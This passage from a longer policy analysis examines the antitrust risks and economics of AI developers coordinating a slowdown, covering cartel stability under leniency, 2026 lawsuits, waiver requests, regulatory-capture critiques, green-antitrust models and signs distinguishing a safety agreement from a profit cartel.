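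Leniency programmes have a similar effect on secret cartels. In the United States, the first company to confess can avoid criminal charges. If it also helps the plaintiffs, it can limit its damages to the actual loss it caused. In the EU, the first company to confess can escape the fine entirely, as Daimler did in the diesel case, though customers may still sue it.

The earlier example, with profits of 10, 16 and 6 and a discount factor of 0.9, can show how these risks affect the decision to defect. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each later period that a court ends the agreement and makes every member pay a penalty, after which the developers race permanently. A defector faces that chance only in the next period, and it can avoid the penalty by confessing first.

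| Penalty | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of defecting without leniency | Value of defecting with leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| 25 | 69 | 68 | 70 |
| 30 | 67 | 67 | 70 |

With no penalty, the risk of a court order lowers the value of the agreement from 100 to 81, but firms still do better by keeping it than by breaking it. With leniency, the agreement fails once the penalty exceeds about 23, which is more than two periods' profit. Without leniency, the threshold is about 29.

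Leniency would matter less for a public restraint agreement, because its members would have little left to confess and because the Justice Department usually reserves criminal charges for price fixing, bid rigging and market division. It would matter more for secret side deals, since a developer that had privately agreed with a rival on prices as well as pace could expose both agreements by confessing.

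Damages for consumers might be smaller than the penalties in the table. If, hypothetically, 50 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a slowdown cost them 5% of that value, the trebled damages would be $1.8 billion. Anthropic earned that much revenue in about ten days of the third quarter. Business customers could claim far more. Even so, a developer might worry more about years of litigation and about state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

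In the historical samples, illegal cartels lasted about as long on average as legal ones, so illegality does not always make an agreement short-lived. But the illegal cartels survived partly because they were secret, and a restraint agreement with published limits and outside evaluators could not be kept secret.

### Lawsuits for slowing down and for not slowing down

The first lawsuit over pacing came six days after Amodei's September essay. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have if they were competing, which made subscriptions less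 valuable.

The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the other executives' posts that day as public acceptance of it, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), a Spanish-language commentary. The plaintiffs object to private agreements among the companies, not to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

So far, the reported dispute has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026). In November, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

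If the case reaches that question, the companies will probably argue that they never agreed on anything. Amodei's essay gave no figure for the pace, his rivals didn't commit to one in their replies, and OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents. The plaintiffs will also have to show a loss, even though the companies have kept releasing better models. But the companies also talked privately, and if the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can demand records of those talks.

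A recent decision in the same federal district suggests that a case can proceed on indirect evidence. Consumers and small businesses accuse Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly restricting the supply of ordinary memory chips since 2022. The chipmakers replied that rivals naturally watch one another like hawks. Judge Noël Wise found that the alleged conduct was more like "hawks flying in formation" and refused to dismiss the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026).

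That decision does not mean the chipmakers broke the law. In 2022, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar suit about earlier supply cuts, so the outcome of such a suit depends on its details. Still, developers that slowed down at the same time, without each having an obvious reason of its own, could spend years defending themselves even if they had never signed an agreement.

Another group of plaintiffs wants the developers to stop. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in a California state court. They rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,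 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which is based on a copy of the complaint. The nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The order would bind Meta too and let a court punish a breach, neither of which a voluntary agreement has done. But it would not cover Chinese developers, and it would freeze the capability gaps between the American ones. If "best current model" included unreleased models, the order would favour the company with the best unreleased model.

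The companies could not safely turn this lawsuit into a restraint agreement. If all five settled it by promising to slow down, subscribers who were not part of the case could probably still sue them over the settlement.

States are also asking courts to restrict OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models follow human values. An order against OpenAI alone would slow it while its rivals continued.

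### The request for a waiver

In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the government would need only to allow, not to join. By October, the request seemed to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

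Current and former antitrust officials have mostly been sceptical. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, collects their views:

| Official | Position | View |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" |
| Stanley Woodward | Associate Attorney General, in charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Existing law can accommodate safety work, and developers with concerns can have a meeting |
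| Lina Khan | Former chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Existing laws already cover dangerous products, and AI has no exemption from them |
| Jonathan Kanter | Former head of the Antitrust Division | Legitimate safety collaboration is already legal, and companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products |

Woodward and Kanter were both talking about cooperation on safety, such as sharing information about threats. Neither said developers may agree to slow down, and the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for such a pact. Miller, a lawyer at the same firm, nonetheless thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Developers can therefore probably test models together but not agree on how fast to build them.

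Ferguson also questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, since a company that wanted a binding law might also want permission to coordinate until Congress passed one. But an exemption granted first would reduce the pressure to pass the law.

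In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they judged collaborations between rivals. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. By July 2026, the agencies were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and several submissions had asked them to protect joint work on AI safety.

In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the agencies explained that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they didn't exchange information about prices, output or business plans. The same approach would suit reports of dangerous model behaviour. It would help much less with a limit on the speed of AI development, because developers would have to discuss their output and business plans.

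The White House accord gives the companies no immunity either, even though the president signed it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus petrol to support its price, and they pointed out in their defence that federal officials had known about the scheme. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval from officials gave no immunity without authority from Congress.

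### Five legal routes to a slowdown

Developers have five main ways to slow down with less antitrust risk.

| Route | Could it cover a joint speed limit? | Who could still bring an antitrust case | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral action | No, each developer sets its own pace | Few plaintiffs would have a case | Rivals have no agreed way to punish a company that speeds up |
| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department accepted the plan | Customers, states and foreign authorities | Monitoring is safer, but the department can change its mind |
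| Safe harbour | Not under current law | Depends on the statute or guidance | Makes joint testing safer, with little effect on pace |
| Statutory exemption | Yes, if Congress included it | Foreign authorities, and states if Congress left their laws in place | Developers could use contracts and bonds, but outsiders could stay out |
| Legal duty on all developers | Yes | Nobody in the US, over obedience to the law | The state punishes defection, and no American developer can opt out |

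In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Courts may find the department's view persuasive, but it does not bind them or private plaintiffs. That view may also change under new leadership. In July, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to run the Antitrust Division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), so Woodward may not be the official who decides.

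Safe harbours protect conduct that meets set conditions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary, reviewable limits that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. A brief pause after a failed test might qualify, but a general slowdown in research probably would not.

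A statutory exemption could go further. Congress already exempts companies that share cyber-threat information, and the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence. In 2020, the government used that act to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An exemption for AI developers would make agreed penalties easier to enforce but would not make Meta join.

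Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to industries' long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. In the 1980s, for example, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. A narrow exemption with government oversight could reduce this danger. But a narrower exemption would also give developers less freedom to renegotiate their limits as models changed.

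A legal duty to show restraint would remove most of the conflict between legality and stability. Developers could keep detailed records, admit inspectors and pay penalties without creating evidence of a conspiracy, because they would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

American antitrust law lets rivals lobby together for such a duty, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore jointly ask Congress to require the same 60-to-90-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors. But if they agreed to start waiting before the law passed, Section 1 would still apply to that agreement.

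## Telling a safety agreement from one that protects profits

American law protects joint lobbying even when companies want a new rule mainly for profit. Their motives matter more to the public, which has to decide whether to support a slowdown. Those motives are hard to judge because a slowdown could make AI developers richer without making anyone safer.

### How slowing down can pay

A frontier model earns its developer money until a better one replaces it. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that an agreed pace would give developers longer to recover what they spent on each model and freeze their relative positions.

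Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs 12 to train and earns 2 a month. If developers replace their models every 8 months, each model earns 16, a profit of 4, or 0.5 a month. If they agree to wait 12 months, each model earns 24, a profit of 12, or 1 a month. The agreement doubles their monthly profit, even though they haven't raised prices or done any extra safety work.

The American Conservative argues that a restraint agreement would suit companies that lose money, because they could cut training budgets "without having to fear being overtaken by hungrier competitors". The immediate saving may be smaller than this suggests. Anthropic, for example, has to pay for much of the computing it rents even if it goes unused, though it could use the chips freed from training to serve paying customers.

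Il Foglio compares an agreed pace of AI development to the Phoebus cartel, which Osram, Philips and General Electric founded in 1924. The cartel limited the life of a light bulb to 1,000 hours and called this standardisation. Its members wanted bulbs to wear out sooner, whereas AI developers would profit from models that stayed saleable for longer. In both cases, customers may never know what better product they missed.

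Extra profit makes an agreement easier to keep. In the earlier example with profits of 10, 16 and 6, the patience threshold was 0.6. If lower training costs raised the profit from keeping the agreement from 10 to 12, the threshold would fall to 0.4. But members that earned enough this way would keep the agreement even if the danger were imaginary, and would want to extend it after a real danger had passed. An agreement's long life therefore doesn't prove that it is about safety. Making the members spend the extra 2 on safety research would partly ease this suspicion, but it would also return the threshold to 0.6.

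### The case against the companies

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express notes that he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. It also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere competes with those companies, but he also knows what it is like to be outside the group.

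In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier and need nobody's permission. He doubts that their motive is purely altruistic because, as Zuckerberg also argued, customers and liability already push companies towards safer models. After the Hugging Face attack, he writes, it is good business to "trade some raw power for reliability and predictability".

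That commercial motive is weaker when a slowdown would make a company lose its lead, particularly with Google so close behind. Sacks also advises the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and such an agreement would itself be coordination between rivals.

Other critics focus on the cost of complying with regulation. Townhall's *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb fixed costs that would put a start-up out of business. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

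This burden is heavier for smaller companies. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate but could take all of a small start-up's money. However, the law Amodei proposed in November would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A company that could afford a $1 billion training run would find the $50 million a nuisance but probably wouldn't give up because of it.

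Railway cartels lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly offer a discount. The American Conservative argues that embedded evaluators would play the same role among AI companies. The comparison is partly fair, because monitoring helps members keep any agreement, whatever its purpose. The magazine also uses the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", a name for alliances between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. The phrase comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which pleased both preachers and illegal sellers.

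Some writers who do not oppose regulation are also suspicious of AI firms' safety proposals. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they also propose a way to structure safety talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but says that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, since the government would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also says that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his company's share sale.

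### How Amodei and others reply

Amodei expected the accusation of regulatory capture, which he says Anthropic has faced before. He mainly answers that the danger is real and that commercial competition can start a "race to the bottom" on safety. Several critics accept much of this. Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Il Foglio accepts that the Hugging Face attack exposed a real problem, and adds that the same proposal can both serve safety and protect profits. Proving that Amodei is sincere would therefore not settle whether the public should support his plan.

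Amodei can also point out that the first step of his plan bound only Anthropic. Il Foglio calls this step credible because admitting evaluators costs money and reduces confidentiality, whereas the other two steps would bind competitors. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model for four months while rivals continued, which is hard to explain as protecting its position. In his second essay, Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points".

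In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Any agreement among rivals has to work this way, since none loses its place if they all slow down together. A critic could quote the phrase as a confession that the aim is profit, but it fits a safety agreement as well as a profit cartel.

Two former officials of the Justice Department's antitrust division offer some support. David Lawrence argues, according to Clubic, that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. Roger Alford thinks the companies want an exemption because none of them wants to disarm alone. Alford's explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma, but a company that wanted protection from competitors would also ask for an exemption.

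### Changing incentives without an agreement

When a company's activity endangers other people, economists' standard remedy is to make the company bear the cost. El Món recommends compulsory independent tests, minimum safety requirements, liability for harm, openness about incidents and open standards. These would push developers towards safety without letting them decide together how much to innovate.

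Suppose that releasing a model three months early earns its developer 10 but brings a 1% chance of causing harm of 3,000. The expected harm is 30, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would wait, whatever its rivals did. But a developer worth only 600 could expect to pay at most 6, and would release early. Tests and minimum standards are needed for harm larger than a company can pay for, because they apply before the harm occurs.

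Liability also partly addresses the complaint about fixed costs, since a small company that does little harm pays little. One of the Townhall articles objected that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. His November essay proposes keeping companies liable even when they comply with AI regulations, which also addresses Il Foglio's warning that official approval might become a defence in court.

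Amodei's November plan now overlaps with much of the economists' list. The remaining disagreement is mainly about the speed limit. Il Foglio calls for the state to standardise how everyone measures safety, but not to limit the pace of development. A strict test would still slow a developer whose model failed it, but not one whose model passed quickly. If the greatest danger comes from AI improving itself faster than people can study it, tests alone may not give researchers enough time.

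### Whether firms that cooperate provide more safety

A similar debate began earlier over the environment. Supporters of "green antitrust" want to allow otherwise illegal agreements between competitors when those agreements help the environment. Their argument closely resembles Amodei's. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement* (2021) explains that a company that acts responsibly alone may lose business to rivals that don't, so chocolate makers, fashion companies and truck manufacturers have sought to act together.

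Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, tested this idea in a model of two firms with similar products. Each firm first invests an amount v in making its product more sustainable, at a cost of rv²/2, and then chooses its output q. The price that firm 1 receives is:

p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

Customers therefore pay more for a more sustainable product. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, is higher when the two products are closer substitutes. The next table shows the model's results for γ = 0.5 and r = 2, scaled so that each result under full competition equals 100.

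| What the firms agree on | Investment in sustainability | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Investment only | 70 | 94 | 103 |
| Output only | 123 | 87 | 100 |
| Both | 74 | 79 | 108 |

Firms invest least in sustainability when they agree on how much to invest. A competing firm invests partly to win customers from its rival, but firms that decide together have less reason to do so because one's gain is the other's loss. If they agree only on output, they compete harder on sustainability, much as the Norwegian cement producers competed on capacity.

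The result changes if one firm's investment also helps its rival, for example by improving the whole industry's reputation. Let s be the amount by which each unit of investment raises demand for the rival's product. When s exceeds γ/2, or 0.25 in this example, firms that agree on investment invest more than firms that compete. At s = 0.5, they invest about 45% more.

Safety that customers notice, such as an AI agent that follows its instructions, fits the basic model. Firms that agreed on how much of it to provide would probably provide less. Protection against a shared disaster fits the exception better, because one developer's caution also protects its rivals' business. The model can't be used to estimate how strong that effect is, because it assumes firms care only about what customers will pay and leaves out harm to people who buy nothing.

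The form of the agreement also matters. A speed limit that left developers free to compete on safety would be somewhat like the agreement on output, although slowing research is not the same as selling fewer units. Common safety standards are closer to the agreement on investment. They could become a ceiling, as the legal requirement did when German carmakers agreed not to clean diesel exhaust much better than the law required. Developers should therefore agree only on minimum standards and remain free to exceed them.

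Schinkel and Treuren conclude in *Green Antitrust* that the evidence so far favours competition. They warn of "cartel greenwashing", in which companies present an ordinary cartel as an environmental project, and of governments using private agreements as an excuse not to regulate. In a related model, they find that agreements on the level of responsible effort reduce that effort even when firms partly want to do good for its own sake. A sincere chief executive at an AI firm would therefore not be enough to reverse the result.

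In *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2025) report a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants acted as firms and chose whether to sell a "fair" product or an "unfair" one that hurt a third person. Some pairs could first agree on what to sell, and all then competed on price. Being able to agree had no significant overall effect on the share of fair products sold or on prices. How much the participants cared about other people seemed to matter more.

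In the experiment, the unfair product hurt someone outside the market, as an AI disaster would, but it did not threaten the sellers' survival. The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that permission to cooperate will produce responsible behaviour, but weaker evidence about companies that fear for their survival. Gomez Martinez and colleagues also cite research in which competition eroded moral behaviour, which gives some support to Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom.

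Outsiders can also cancel the benefit of a sincere agreement. Schinkel and Spiegel describe a plan by Dutch energy companies to close five coal plants, about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The competition authority objected partly because other companies could have bought the unused emission permits and polluted instead.

### Five things to watch

Schinkel (2023) would ask whether companies in any green agreement really lose by moving first, whether only an agreement can solve that problem, and whether they still need the agreement afterwards. Outsiders will struggle to answer these questions about AI agreements, but they can look for more visible signs.

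| Question | Sign of protected profits | Sign of a safety purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Do prices and margins rise? | Prices rise even for older models that the limit doesn't cover | Companies keep competing on price |
| Where does the saved money go? | To shareholders or to winning customers | To safety staff and computing |
| Can newcomers join? | Members choose who may join | Published terms, the same for everyone |
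| Who sets and lifts the limit? | The members | A public body, using published criteria |
| Does it expire? | It continues without review | It ends unless someone shows that the danger remains |

No joint speed limit is in force, so nobody can compare prices before and after one. OpenAI has been cutting prices to win business customers from Anthropic, which is not how members of a price cartel behave. If a limit did begin, the prices of older models would be especially informative because safety would give companies no reason to raise them, though they might still rise if customers had fewer new models to switch to. Margins will be hard to compare while OpenAI publishes no accounts and Google sells much of its AI together with other products. El Món warns that the main harm may appear in models that arrive six months late or experiments that nobody runs, rather than in prices.

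There is a little evidence about how firms use their resources. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week went specifically to safety, according to El Món. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from model training and operation, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. This fits a safety purpose, but the figures come from Anthropic, and a single week is a poor baseline. If the company moved a tenth of its other research computing to safety, the share would rise from 6% to about 15%. Regular figures checked by an evaluator would show whether it had done so. Comparable figures for OpenAI and Google are missing.

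The September plan does not specify the terms on which a new company could join an agreement. The November plan is clearer because one law would apply to every company at or near the frontier. It might help challengers, since a developer well behind the frontier would not have to wait 60 to 90 days before using its new model for research. However, AI Central notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Il Foglio suggests basing thresholds on a model's abilities and dangerous uses rather than its developer's budget, and accrediting several evaluators so that no single one controls entry.

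Anthropic does worst on who sets and lifts the limit. It chose the length of its own training delay and will decide when to end it, as Tech Trenches objects. A company acting alone can't avoid this, but it would be a serious fault in a joint agreement. OpenAI's statement of 30 November calls for limits on superintelligence but gives no numerical threshold and names no body to enforce one. Amodei's November principles, by contrast, would let a government agency block a model or extend the waiting period.

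The draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October was less demanding than those principles. As Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, whereas the November essay proposes that federal law be a minimum that states can exceed. An Anthropic policy official said within days that the company would revise the part about state rules, so it may have changed its mind. The next bill it supports will be better evidence of what it wants than either essay.

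None of the proposals has a clear expiry date. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but this was an estimate of the time needed rather than a promise to stop. The November principles, as Mynavi News lists them, let an agency extend the waiting period but set no date for the rule itself to end. A known end date weakens a private agreement, as the earlier model showed, but a law avoids most of that problem because the state would punish violations until the last day. Congress could let the speed limit lapse after two years unless the agency published evidence that it was still needed. The companies that profited from the limit would then have no vote on renewing it.
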